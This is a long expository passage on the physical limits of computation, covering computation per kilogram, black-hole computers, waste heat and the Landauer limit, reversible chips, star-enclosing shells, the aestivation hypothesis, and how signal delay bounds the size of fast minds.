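NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack performs 1.26 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second. If it weighs about as much as the older rack, 1.5 tonnes, its computation per kilogram, κ, is 8.4 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second, or 2 × 10¹⁷ elementary operations per second. Comparing the 8-bit figure directly with Lloyd's limit, which counts elementary operations, would exaggerate the room for improvement by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or eight doublings.

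Today's chips are also far slower than the energy they use would allow. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor dissipates about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, that much energy could support 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Real chips run at a few billion cycles per second, about a hundred million times slower. The main reason is that a transistor moves many electrons to register one bit, which makes it reliable and easy to manufacture but isn't required by physics. Some small quantum computers already store a bit on a single atomic nucleus and flip it as fast as the energy of its interaction with a magnetic field allows. They are still slow because that interaction is very weak and nearly all the energy of the nucleus remains in its mass.

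Eric Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes a design closer to ordinary engineering, a mechanical computer in which sliding rods a few atoms wide block or release one another. Drexler estimated that a processor with a million of these interlocks would fit in a cube 400 nanometres wide, run at about a billion cycles per second and use about 60 billionths of a watt. If the cube were solid diamond, it would weigh 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms, so a kilogram would contain about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ processors. If every interlock did useful work in every cycle, κ would be about 4 × 10³⁰. Counting only the arithmetic in each instruction, as for the AI rack, gives about 7 × 10²⁶. The kilogram would draw about 270 megawatts, so heat would be the more immediate obstacle.

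The next ceiling is for solid matter with no machinery in it larger than an atom. Chemical bonds typically have energies of a few electronvolts, and one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) is a reasonable estimate of the energy that an atom in a solid could put to work without breaking loose. A kilogram of carbon contains 5.0 × 10²⁵ atoms. One electronvolt for each comes to 8 million joules, about twice the energy released by a kilogram of TNT. Multiplying by 6 × 10³³ operations per second per joule gives

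κ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram

Lloyd used a similar method to estimate about 10⁴⁰, from 10²⁵ atomic nuclei that each flip 10¹⁵ times a second. The figure for carbon is higher mainly because its atoms are light, so a kilogram contains more of them.

In the table below, headroom is the number of factors of ten between each ceiling and the Vera Rubin rack.

| Computer | κ, in elementary operations per second per kilogram | Headroom | Doublings |
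|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin rack (2026) | 2 × 10¹⁷ | – | – |
| Drexler's mechanical processors | 7 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10³⁰ | 10 to 13 | 32 to 44 |
| Solid carbon, 1 eV per atom at work | 5 × 10⁴⁰ | 23 | 78 |
| All rest energy at work | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 33 | 111 |

Drexler's higher figure is ten orders of magnitude below the one for solid carbon. Each interlock uses about 11,000 atoms where the ideal solid uses one, and it moves about a billion times a second where an atom could flip about 10¹⁵ times. Closing that gap would require a material in which every atom is a working logic gate, with no mass left over for wires, power or structure, and nobody has a design for one. Its memory would also be hard to use. Lloyd calculates that, with one bit stored per atom, reading 10²³ bits in sequence at a trillion bits per second would take thousands of years.

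The gap of ten orders of magnitude, or about 33 doublings, between solid carbon and Lloyd's figure comes entirely from rest energy. A carbon atom's rest energy is about 11 billion electronvolts, and the solid uses only one of those electronvolts for computation. Using the rest would destroy the solid, so the last 33 doublings are available only to something like the ultimate laptop or a black hole. Citing Lloyd's figure as the headroom for computers made of ordinary matter therefore overstates it by those 33 doublings.

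The comparison also favours the higher rungs, because it counts the mass of the rack's frame, cables and cooling plates but not the mass of the equipment that would support the other machines. The silicon in the rack's 72 chips weighs about 200 grams. Counting silicon alone would raise the rack's κ about 7,000-fold and cut every headroom in the table by nearly four orders of magnitude. Counting the other machines' supporting equipment would cut the headrooms further.

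Even with both corrections, an intelligence could multiply its computation many times without using more matter. Matching Drexler's processors alone would raise computation per kilogram by 6 to 9.5 orders of magnitude if only silicon is counted, though fast growth in total computation could still use up that gain.

### Black holes as computers

A black hole, Smart's proposed destination, has no higher κ than the ultimate laptop. Reilly and Lloyd calculate that exactly half of a black hole's energy is available for computation, which would make its κ lower than the laptop's. But a black hole's energy is already concentrated, so unlike the laptop, it would not need a box to hold a billion-degree gas.

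In principle, someone could program a black hole by encoding data in the matter that forms it. The hole would process the data and return the answer in Hawking radiation, the faint glow that Stephen Hawking predicted all black holes emit. This works only if the radiation carries information about what fell in. Lloyd and Ng reported in 2004 that most physicists, by then including Hawking, thought it did, though they disagreed about how. Working out how to prepare the matter and read the result would also require a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists don't yet have.

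Smaller black holes are hotter and evaporate faster. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, while Lloyd and Ng estimate 10⁻²¹ seconds. A formula in Dvali and Osmanov (2023), *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, gives about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds for the hole to lose half its mass. The lifetime depends on how many kinds of particle the hole can emit, which nobody knows at such high temperatures.

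By Lloyd's estimate, the black hole would perform about 10³² operations before it disappeared. A Vera Rubin rack would take about ten thousand years to do the same, while a kilogram of carbon at the ordinary-matter ceiling would take two nanoseconds and not be used up. Sustaining the hole would require about 10¹⁹ kilograms of new matter every second, which would use up the Earth's mass in about a week. A civilisation could avoid this only by capturing nearly all the radiation and feeding it back in. A machine with a high κ can therefore still need a large mass if it consumes its own matter.

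A black hole's lifetime grows with the cube of its mass. Dvali and Osmanov consider a hole of about 1,200 tonnes, which would lose half its mass in about a second. Making it would take as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about a week. They argue that any sufficiently advanced civilisation will end up using black holes, because nothing else of the same size can store as much information, and the laws of gravity and quantum physics are the same for everyone.

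That argument compares objects of the same size. For a given mass, small black holes store little. The 1,200-tonne hole would hold about 5 × 10²⁸ bits, or 5 × 10²² per kilogram, about a thousandth of what a kilogram of carbon could hold with one bit on each atom. A civilisation short of matter would therefore do better with carbon. The hole might be preferable if space were scarce or the parts had to be extremely close together.

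Reading a black hole's memory is also slow. The information starts to come out only once the hole has lost about half its mass. This wait grows with the cube of the mass, while storage grows only with the square. Ten equal holes merged into one would store ten times as much as they did separately but take a thousand times as long to read. Dvali and Osmanov conclude that advanced civilisations would use many small holes rather than a few large ones. An Earth-mass hole would take on the order of 10⁵⁰ years to start returning its information, which would make it a very poor computer for anyone outside.

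Small black holes would be difficult to make. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator ever built, can probe distances down to about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, and a one-kilogram hole is nearly a hundred million times smaller than that. Dvali and Osmanov expect builders to make small holes by colliding particles at extremely high energies. They also mention objects they call saturons, which are not black holes but should store and release information in much the same way. Physicists may be able to reproduce the mechanism with cold atoms. A saturon would hold less information than a black hole of the same size.

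Computers made of small black holes would also be bright. The one-second hole would emit neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, with energies of around 48 trillion electronvolts. Dvali and Osmanov estimate that IceCube, a neutrino detector at the South Pole, could pick up the signal if about 2,500 civilisations in our galaxy each used a star's entire energy output to make such holes. Smart expects transcended civilisations to disappear from view, which fits cold, massive black holes much better than the small, fast ones that would make useful computers.

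### Slowed time

*The transcension hypothesis* gives another reason to move close to a black hole: time runs more slowly there. A civilisation near a hole could see the distant future of the universe after a short wait, which Smart calls "forward time travel". Astronomy's *Is time on our side?* reports that time near a neutron star, the collapsed core of a massive star, runs about 25% slower than on Earth. Near a black hole, there is no limit to the slowing. A clock held above a non-rotating hole, at a height of 1% of the hole's radius, runs about ten times slower than one far away.

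This slowing of time is a disadvantage for a computer. By its own clock, it would still perform as many operations per second as before, but by a distant clock it would perform only a tenth as many. An intelligence there would do one year's worth of thinking while its rivals elsewhere had ten years to think, build and improve their machines.

The Margolus–Levitin bound gives the same answer. Lowering a kilogram slowly toward a black hole releases energy, just as lowering a weight on Earth does. Once it reaches the point where clocks run ten times slower, it has in principle delivered 90% of its rest energy to whoever is lowering it. To a distant observer, the kilogram has only 10% of its energy left, so its maximum rate of computation has also fallen to 10%. The other 90% of the energy could run a computer far from the hole, so the total rate would be the same as if the kilogram had never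 moved.

Slowed time near a black hole does help someone who is waiting for a result. A person who wanted the answer to a very long calculation could leave the computer as far from the hole as possible, stay near the hole, and come back when the calculation had finished. The computer would do no more work than before, but the person would have aged less.

Slowed time could also help with expansion, because it would shorten the wait for distant ships and messages. According to *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025), a civilisation that used the whole output of a star could slow its time by a factor of 10,000 and spread across the galaxy. Light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, but that civilisation would experience the trip as about ten years.

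## Power, cooling and waste heat

A kilogram of Drexler's mechanical processors would have to shed about 270 megawatts of heat to keep from overheating. Heat removal limits the size and speed of most dense designs long before quantum mechanics does.

### Why a large machine overheats

Every part of a solid machine produces heat, but the heat can leave only through the surface. Doubling the width of a ball multiplies its volume by eight and its surface by only four. In empty space, each square metre of surface at temperature T can radiate at most σT⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. If every cubic metre of a ball of radius R produces p watts, the ball can hold a steady temperature only if

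p × (4/3)πR³ ≤ 4πR² × σT⁴

which simplifies to

p ≤ 3σT⁴/R

A ball in space, cooled only by its own surface at 300 kelvin, can produce at most 1,380 watts per cubic metre if its radius is one metre. A resting human body produces about as much per cubic metre. With a radius of one kilometre, the limit falls to 1.4 watts per cubic metre. The older NVIDIA cabinet produces about 84,000 watts per cubic metre, so a ball of such equipment could have a radius of no more than 1.6 centimetres.

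The heat a surface can radiate rises with the fourth power of its temperature. A ball at 1,000 kelvin could radiate 123 times as much heat as one of the same size at 300 kelvin, though silicon chips would fail long before they got that hot. Adding fins increases heat loss by less than their surface area suggests, because some of the heat from one fin lands on the next. In *Engines of Parsimony*, Earley (2020) measures the useful area as that of the smallest surface without hollows that encloses the whole machine.

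A ball with 1,000 times the mass of another has only 100 times the surface through which to shed heat. If each operation releases a fixed amount of heat and both balls are as hot as they can safely get, the larger one can do only 100 times as many operations per second, so its computational density, κ, is a tenth of the smaller one's. Earley concludes that in a large ordinary machine, only the outermost layer can compute, while the interior must lie idle or serve as storage.

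A builder can avoid this by spreading the machine into a thin sheet or a swarm, so that area grows in proportion to mass and κ stays the same. The machine then takes up much more room, so heat limits volume more directly than it limits mass. But radiators also have mass. At 300 kelvin, the kilogram of Drexler's processors would need about 0.6 square kilometres of radiating area. A flat sheet that radiates from both faces would have to cover 0.3 square kilometres and, if it were as thin as kitchen foil, would weigh about 13 tonnes. Counting the foil but not the pipes, κ falls by a factor of about 13,000. The processors' advantage over the Vera Rubin rack shrinks by 4.1 orders of magnitude, from 9.5–13.3 orders of magnitude to 5.4–9.2. A radiator made of the same foil would add only about 11 kilograms to the rack.

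### The least heat an erased bit can release

Cooling would be easier if each operation released less heat, but the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer identified a minimum for ordinary computers in 1961. Michael Frank, an engineer who has worked since the 1990s on computers that get around this minimum, explains where it comes from in *Back to the Future* (2018).

The known laws of physics never turn two different detailed states into the same state. Someone who knew the exact state of every particle in a sealed box could, in principle, work out its state at any earlier time. Resetting a bit to 0, whatever it held before, seems to break this rule, since a 0 and a 1 both end up as a 0. In fact the old value survives, scrambled into the random motion of the surrounding atoms. That adds at least k ln 2 to their entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding entropy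 S to surroundings at temperature T takes heat equal to T × S, so erasing one bit releases at least

kT ln 2

This is the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts.

Chips still use far more energy than the Landauer limit. The Vera Rubin rack uses up to 240 kilowatts to perform 1.26 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations a second. That is 1.9 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 66 million times the limit, which is close to Earley's 2020 estimate of a hundred million for conventional computers. But one 8-bit operation takes about 250 elementary operations, so each elementary operation uses about 270,000 times the limit, which leaves 5.4 orders of magnitude of room for improvement.

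Ordinary chips will probably never use most of that headroom. Random thermal motion can flip a bit that holds too little energy, so a signal has to be well above the noise. In MIRI's interview *Mike Frank on reversible computing*, Frank estimates that any reliable device of the ordinary kind must dissipate at least about one electronvolt per bit operation at room temperature, some 56 times the Landauer limit. Silicon dissipates much more because each signal has to charge wide transistors, the wires between them and several gates further along, as *The Reversible Computing Scaling Path* (Frank, 2022) explains. Frank expects practical silicon logic to level off near 1,000 electronvolts per bit. The rack averages about 4,800 per elementary operation, some of which goes to memory and moving data. If Frank is right, ordinary silicon can cut its energy per operation by perhaps another factor of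 five.

Forecasts of this kind have come too early before, though the physical argument is sounder than the dates. In *Introduction to Reversible Computing* (2005), Frank expected ordinary devices to stop improving by about 2015, but allowed that specialised hardware might yield another factor of 100. Chips kept getting more efficient after 2015, partly through such hardware.

### Colder machines need larger radiators

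The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder machine can erase bits for less energy. It also radiates much more weakly. A machine that erases N bits per second at the limit produces N kT ln 2 watts, and each square metre of radiator disposes of σT⁴ watts. Dividing the first by the second gives the radiating area:

A = N k ln 2 / (σT³)

The table uses 10³⁰ erasures per second, about as many as the elementary operations of three billion Vera Rubin racks.

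| Temperature | Power | Radiating area |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 9.6 GW | 0.17 km² |
| 300 K | 2.9 GW | 6.3 km² |
| 100 K | 0.96 GW | 170 km² |
| 30 K | 0.29 GW | 6,300 km² |

Cooling the machine from 300 to 30 kelvin cuts its power by 90% but makes its radiator 1,000 times larger. If the radiator were made of kitchen foil, its mass would grow from about 130 tonnes to 130,000. For a given rate of bit erasure N, power is proportional to T and radiator area to 1/T³, so the product of area and the cube of power is the same at every temperature. Power and area can therefore both be made small only by erasing fewer bits.

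The formula overstates the area. Light leaving a surface carries away entropy of (4/3)σT³ per square metre per second, a third more than the formula assumes, so an ideal radiator could be a quarter smaller (Wright 2023, *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*). The correction is the same at every temperature, so it doesn't change the trade-off.

Refrigerating a chip doesn't reduce the total heat released. To keep a chip at 30 kelvin in a room at 300, an ideal refrigerator needs nine joules of work for every joule of heat it removes. The room then receives ten joules, the same amount the chip would have released at room temperature (Frank 2005). Real refrigerators need more work than ideal ones, so they release more heat.

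*Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports that a superconducting memory bit can switch using an estimated five times the Landauer limit at its operating temperature of about 4 kelvin (−269 °C). Its makers claim a million-fold advantage over today's chips, but refrigeration reduces this. Frank's 2022 slides allow a factor of 1,000 for large-scale cooling to 4 kelvin, which would leave an advantage of about a thousandfold.

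### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase much. Reversible computing avoids erasure by using only steps that can be undone.

An OR gate gives 1 if either of its two inputs is 1. If the gate discards its inputs, an answer of 1 isn't enough to recover them, so information is lost. If the gate instead keeps both inputs and writes its answer into a bit known to hold 0, each starting state leads to a different final state, so the step can run backwards.

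A machine that keeps every intermediate result soon fills its memory, and Landauer thought it would eventually have to erase them. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, found a way to avoid this. The machine runs the whole calculation, keeping every intermediate result, and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the calculation backwards, which returns all the working memory to its original blank state so that it can be used again. The machine ends up with the original input and the answer. This takes roughly twice as many steps and enough memory to hold the intermediate results. Later methods need less memory but more time.

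Avoiding erasure does not eliminate all the waste, because ordinary circuits also lose energy when they switch. A chip usually stores a 1 by connecting a wire abruptly to the power supply, and later stores a 0 by draining the charge to ground. All the signal's energy turns into heat in the process. A reversible chip raises the voltage gradually, then returns the charge to an oscillating circuit for use in the next cycle.

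Operating more slowly saves energy. Moving a charge Q through a resistance r over a time t takes a current of Q/t, and the heat released is (Q/t)² × r × t, or Q²r/t. Heat per operation is therefore proportional to speed, and Frank uses the ratio of heat to speed to compare technologies.

Write b for that ratio and suppose that n devices each perform f operations per second. Each operation releases bf joules, so

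P = n × f × bf = nbf²

Total computation is C = nf. Solving the first equation for f and substituting gives

C = √(nP/b)

At a fixed power, total computation grows as the square root of the number of devices. With four times as many devices, each runs at half speed and releases half as much heat per operation, so together they do twice as many operations on the same power. Solving the formula for power gives P = bC²/n, so doubling the devices halves the power needed for the same work. Hannah Earley, who co-founded the chip company Vaire Computing after the 2020 paper, told FirstPrinciples that two chips at half speed match one at full speed for half the power bill, but that the second chip is an added expense.

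Reversible computing reduces energy use and makes extra matter more useful. With ordinary chips at a fixed power, extra matter soon stops helping, because each operation uses the same energy however slowly the machine runs. With reversible chips, it keeps helping well beyond that point.

Spreading computation over more, slower devices saves energy only up to a point, because real devices leak a little power even when idle. If each of n devices runs at frequency f and leaks w watts, the total power is P = n(bf² + w). For a given power supply, total computation peaks at n = P/2w devices, where each operation uses 2√(bw) joules, the minimum possible. This agrees with Frank's 2022 result that the minimum energy per operation falls with the square root of leakage. Halving the leakage doubles the best number of devices but raises total computation by only about 40%, so better devices favor larger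 machines. Frank calculates that a thousandfold cut in the lifetime cost of computing would need 48 million times less leakage and devices 59,000 times cheaper to make. Progress of that kind would also involve many more devices.

Frank finds that the performance of a reversible machine with surface area A and thickness d grows as A√d, while an ordinary machine's grows only as A. The formula above gives the same result, since the number of devices is proportional to A × d and the power the surface can shed is proportional to A. Earley proves that no design can scale better at large sizes if the machine must exchange heat with its surroundings. A reversible ball with 1,000 times the mass could do about 316 times as many operations per second, compared with 100 times for an ordinary one. The reversible ball's κ would still fall, but to about a third of its original value rather than a tenth.

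A machine that released no heat could compute throughout its whole volume. Physicists have imagined one made of perfectly elastic billiard balls rolling on a frictionless table. Bennett calculated that turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would, through gravity alone, disturb the balls' paths enough to ruin the calculation within a few hundred collisions. Any real machine has to correct its errors by erasing bits, which releases heat.

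Communication also dissipates energy. The parts of a large reversible machine may drift out of step, and bringing them back into step destroys information about how far they had drifted. According to Frank's slides, Earley found that this dissipates about as much energy as ordinary erasure. If the parts have to coordinate often, a large machine loses the favourable scaling, though it may keep some fixed advantage. The scheme therefore suits many nearly separate calculations much better than a single mind whose parts constantly exchange information.

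### What working chips recover

The most advanced reversible chip with published measurements is Vaire's Ice River, made with an ordinary silicon process and tested in 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* quotes Frank, who joined Vaire in 2024, as calling it the first chip to combine reversible logic with a pendulum-like power supply on board. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers, at 500 million cycles per second. A factor above 1 means the chip saves energy overall.

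Science News' *Low power, high tech* reports that the chip used around 30% less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computations. This agrees with the factor of 1.41 if that factor means that a conventional adder would use 1.41 times as much energy, a saving of 29%. The gain is 0.15 orders of magnitude, while 5.4 orders of magnitude separate the Vera Rubin rack from the Landauer limit. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* still described Vaire's work as a promising component that further demonstrators would have to follow.

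Speed is the main difficulty. In 2005 Frank estimated that the heat a then-recent transistor technology released per operation rose by 0.003 electronvolts for every thousand operations per second. The transistors would have to slow to about 6,000 operations per second to reach the Landauer limit of 0.018 electronvolts, whereas modern chips run at billions. To get below the limit at a billion operations per second, a device would have to release about 170,000 times less heat at the same speed. Frank listed proposals that might be between 10⁵ and 10¹² times better than transistors.

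Frank's 2018 article cites superconducting laboratory circuits that released less heat per device than the limit for ordinary logic. The 2022 slides describe Japanese circuits that, in simulations, fall below that limit even at 4 kelvin, at about 10 million operations per second. These circuits still need refrigeration.

The boldest design is a mechanical logic gate, worked out by Ralph Merkle and colleagues, made of diamond-like bars that rotate around single chemical bonds. By their calculation, it would release 3.9 × 10⁻²⁶ joules per operation at around a billion cycles per second, about 74,000 times less than the Landauer limit at room temperature. With such gates, the 10³⁰ operations per second in the table above would take 39 kilowatts instead of 2.9 gigawatts, and the radiator would shrink from 6 square kilometres to 85 square metres. Nobody can build such a gate yet. Running the gates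 ten times slower would cut the power by another 90% but require ten times as many gates for the same computation.

### A computer around a star

A civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible might build its computers around a star and use all the light. Jason Wright, an astronomer at Pennsylvania State University, worked out what size and temperature would suit such a machine if it erased bits at the Landauer limit. For a star of luminosity L and surface temperature T*, surrounded by a complete shell at temperature T, the number of erasures per second is

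N = (4/3) × (L / k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T*)

The term 1/T reflects the entropy that the shell sends into space, and 1/T* the entropy that arrives with the starlight. The difference is the entropy that the computers can add. A larger shell computes more because it spreads the same heat over more area and is therefore cooler. But its temperature falls only as the inverse square root of its radius, while its area grows as the square. If mass is proportional to area, computation far from the star grows only as the fourth root of mass. In Wright's example, doubling the mass adds about 20% more computation.

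For the Sun's luminosity and temperature, the formula gives these results, with distances in astronomical units (1 au is the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

| Radius of shell | Temperature | Erasures per second | Mass, relative to 1 au | Computation per kilogram, relative to 1 au |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 au | 1,245 K | 3.4 × 10⁴⁶ | 0.01 | 27 |
| 1 au | 394 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1 | 1 |
| 10 au | 125 K | 4.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 100 | 0.03 |

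The innermost shell does about a quarter of the work of the middle one with a hundredth of the mass. Wright concludes that the best use of limited mass is a small, hot sphere, and that a builder without enough material for a complete sphere should build a partial one as close to the star as the machinery can withstand. A small complete shell needs less mass than a large one but the same power, since any complete shell uses all of the Sun's 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at 1 au would need roughly the mass of the Earth, so one at 0.1 au would need about the mass of the Moon.

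Wright's result also weakens the case for a "Matrioshka brain", Robert Bradbury's design of nested shells, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. For two shells at temperatures T₁ and T₂, the inner one contributes 1/T₁ − 1/T* and the outer one 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The sum is 1/T₂ − 1/T*, the same as the outer shell would achieve alone. If the engines that turn light into power are less than perfectly efficient, inner shells reduce the total.

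Nesting shells of computers around a star would not help if the computers ran near the Landauer limit, but Wright finds that it could help more primitive ones, such as today's chips, which use the same energy per operation at almost any temperature. Each shell can do useful work with heat already used by the previous one, so five shells between 1,000 and 10 kelvin could together do 3.56 times as much work as one would expect from the star's total output.

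### Far from any star

Jacob Cannell argued in 2015 that advanced civilisations would be short of metal and cold places rather than energy, which would give them reason to settle far from stars. An unshaded ball at the Earth's distance from the Sun settles at about 280 kelvin. Its temperature falls in inverse proportion to the square root of distance, so it would have to be nearly 90 au from the Sun, about three times as far as Neptune, to reach 30 kelvin. A civilisation could stay cold much closer to a star by using shade, though. The James Webb Space Telescope, which stays close to the Earth's distance from the Sun, cools its mirrors to roughly 40 kelvin behind a sunshield.

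A civilisation that cared only about its total computation would do better running cold, while one in a hurry or with rivals would do better warm. An Earth-sized planet covered in computers that erase bits at the Landauer limit and radiate from the whole surface could erase 8 × 10³⁷ bits per second at 300 kelvin, but only a thousandth as many at 30 kelvin. The colder planet would use 10,000 times less power, so the same stock of fuel would last 10,000 times as long and allow ten times as many erasures.

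Cannell's case also relies on reversible computers, which would erase few bits. Cold also lets them use lower energy barriers between 0 and 1. A bit flips by accident when random thermal motion carries it over the barrier, and the chance of that depends on the barrier's height divided by temperature. A barrier a tenth as high is therefore as reliable at 30 kelvin as the full barrier is at 300. This scaling holds until the barrier is so low or thin that bits flip mainly by quantum tunnelling.

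Cannell expects a metal shortage, which fits the square-root law. Once power is easy to obtain and devices are reversible, the obvious way to compute more is to add devices, even for a dark civilisation that uses very little power.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Empty space is now at about 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and it cools as the universe expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that advanced civilisations are waiting for it to get colder, when the same energy would allow more computation. The paper calls this aestivation, the summer counterpart of hibernation.

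The argument for saving energy until the universe is colder starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. This minimum is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase more bits in a colder universe. The universe should cool for about 1.4 trillion years, until it reaches a minimum temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin set by the accelerating expansion of space. A joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. Reversible computing would not remove the reason to wait, because even a reversible machine has to erase its errors.

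A civilisation could stop waiting earlier, when the universe cools to about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which should happen in roughly 270 billion years. Below that temperature, errors would come mainly from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling would not prevent. Waiting also requires patience and a government that can stop anyone from using the fuel early.

Sandberg and colleagues assume that these civilisations first expand over a large region and take control of its contents, then wait with compact, mostly inactive equipment. While waiting, they would use almost no power but could control the mass of many galaxies. They should also try to stop natural processes from wasting the resources they are saving, so if the idea is right, astronomers should see such processes strongly suppressed.

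Two years later, Charles Bennett himself, with Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel, disputed the physics in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They argue that erasure really uses up negentropy, the gap between a system's present entropy and the most it could hold. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature.

Their example is a pair of objects, one hot and one cold. An ideal engine can run on the heat that flows between them and use the work to move entropy out of a computer's memory and into the colder object, until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it erases depends only on how far the pair was from equilibrium at the start. None of the entropy goes into the sky, so the sky's temperature makes no difference, and the civilisation loses nothing by erasing the bits now instead of waiting for the sky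 to cool.

Sandberg and colleagues assumed that a civilisation must dump its entropy into the background radiation. Bennett and colleagues reply that today's universe has many other places to put it, because stars, planets and gas are very far from equilibrium with one another. Waiting for the radiation to cool would let a civilisation get more bit erasures from a reservoir of heat, but only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought it all to the same temperature.

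A civilisation could build an insulated box around some of today's background radiation, let the sky outside grow colder, and later run an engine on the temperature difference between reservoirs, without sending entropy into the open sky. Each box takes some matter, so the falling temperature gives a civilisation another reason to seize as much matter as it can, including matter with no other use. Bennett and colleagues admit that their model omits effects that could matter in the very distant future, such as the thinning of the radiation and the limits of insulation. Their objection to waiting now doesn't depend on those effects, because it concerns matter that is already out of equilibrium today.

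## Signal delay and the size of a fast mind

Spreading a machine out makes it easier to cool, but signals then take longer to cross it. Nothing travels faster than light, so builders can deal with this delay only by placing the parts closer together or designing them to communicate less often. Faster parts also lose more potential work during the same delay.

### The greatest distance between parts

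Write S for the speed-up factor, the number of times faster than a human brain a mind runs. A mind with S = 1,000 experiences 1,000 seconds, called subjective seconds, for every second on the clock. If two of its parts are a distance d apart, a message and its reply take 2d/c seconds by the clock, where c is the speed of light, or 2dS/c subjective seconds. If the mind can tolerate a round trip of τ (tau) subjective seconds, its parts can be no farther apart than

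d = cτ / 2S

A mind that thinks ten times faster must be ten times narrower to have the same signal delay relative to its thinking speed, so it has a thousandth of the volume.

How much delay a mind can tolerate depends on what its parts do together. Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, estimates that a signal crosses a human brain in about a millisecond, roughly as long as one cycle of a neuron. Parts that work together as closely as neurons might therefore tolerate two milliseconds for a round trip. People in conversation hardly notice a delay of a fifth of a second and find two seconds awkward, while people who write letters can wait much longer.

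| Tolerated round trip, in subjective time | S = 10³ | S = 10⁶ | S = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds (across a brain and back) | 300 m | 30 cm | 0.3 mm |
| 0.2 seconds (a human reaction) | 30 km | 30 m | 3 cm |
| 2 seconds (an awkward phone call) | 300 km | 300 m | 30 cm |
| 1 day | 13 million km | 13,000 km | 13 km |
| 1 year | 4.7 billion km | 4.7 million km | 4,700 km |

These distances assume that signals travel at the speed of light in empty space. Optical fibres carry them at about 70% of that speed (Sandberg, 2018, *There is plenty of time at the bottom*), so a mind connected by fibre would have to be about 30% smaller across.

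A mind running a million times faster than ours could be the size of a football or wider than the Earth, depending on how much signal delay it tolerates. Only the parts that must stay in close contact have to fit in a small space. *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (2025) proposes a size limit for a unified conscious mind, whose parts must affect one another within 100 to 500 milliseconds at human speed. That limit is 10⁷ to 10⁸ metres, about the size of the Earth or larger. At a million times human speed, it would be tens of metres to about 150 metres.

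Delay also limits how much computation can go into a single decision. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) argues that a given response time limits how much computing power an agent, or a group of agents in contact, can use. If the answer is due in t seconds, only parts within a distance of ct/2 can receive the question and reply in time. The number of such parts grows as t³ and the time each has to work grows as t, so the available computation grows as t⁴ and falls by a factor of 16 when the deadline is halved.

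A builder can compensate for signal delay by packing more computation into each cubic metre, either by raising computational density, κ, or by squeezing the same machinery into less space, which leaves κ unchanged. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) reports that the physicist Frank Wilczek has suggested delay might lead a very advanced civilisation to "embrace the small". This suggestion concerns volume, and a small volume can still contain a lot of matter.

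### Henson's city in the ocean

Keith Henson, an engineer and early campaigner for space settlement, applied the same reasoning to whole societies in the 2012 article *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. Henson imagines people copying their minds into computers. Human reaction times suggest that the brain effectively runs at about 200 cycles per second, and electronics can easily run a million times faster. Henson expects people to use that speed because quick thinking is attractive, and then to compete to think fastest. Physical movement would feel very slow to them, so they would live in simulations.

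Henson's delays at a million-fold speed-up need some correction.

| Round trip to | Time by the clock | Henson's subjective delay | Corrected, S = 10⁶ | Corrected, S = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other side of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 3 days | 1.5 days | 4 years |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 2 months | 1 month | 81 years |
| The far side of the Earth's orbit | 33 minutes | 2,169 years | 63 years | 63,000 years |
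| A ship 10 light years away | 20 years | 20 million years | 20 million years | 20 billion years |

The largest error concerns the far side of the Earth's orbit, about 300 million kilometres away. Light takes 1,996 seconds to get there and back, which a mind running a million times faster than a human's would experience as 63 years. Henson doubted that a single society could function if replies took two thousand years. A 63-year wait would still be very inconvenient, but it is a much weaker reason to give up on building computers around a star.

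Henson takes two subjective seconds as the longest acceptable delay in a conversation, so at a million-fold speed-up everyone must be within 300 metres of each other. The community is a hollow sphere 300 metres in diameter, with a single layer of minds covering its surface of about 283,000 square metres. Each mind occupies a cube 10 centimetres wide, based on Drexler's estimate that a human-class computer would be about the size of a coffee cup. The sphere therefore holds about 28 million minds.

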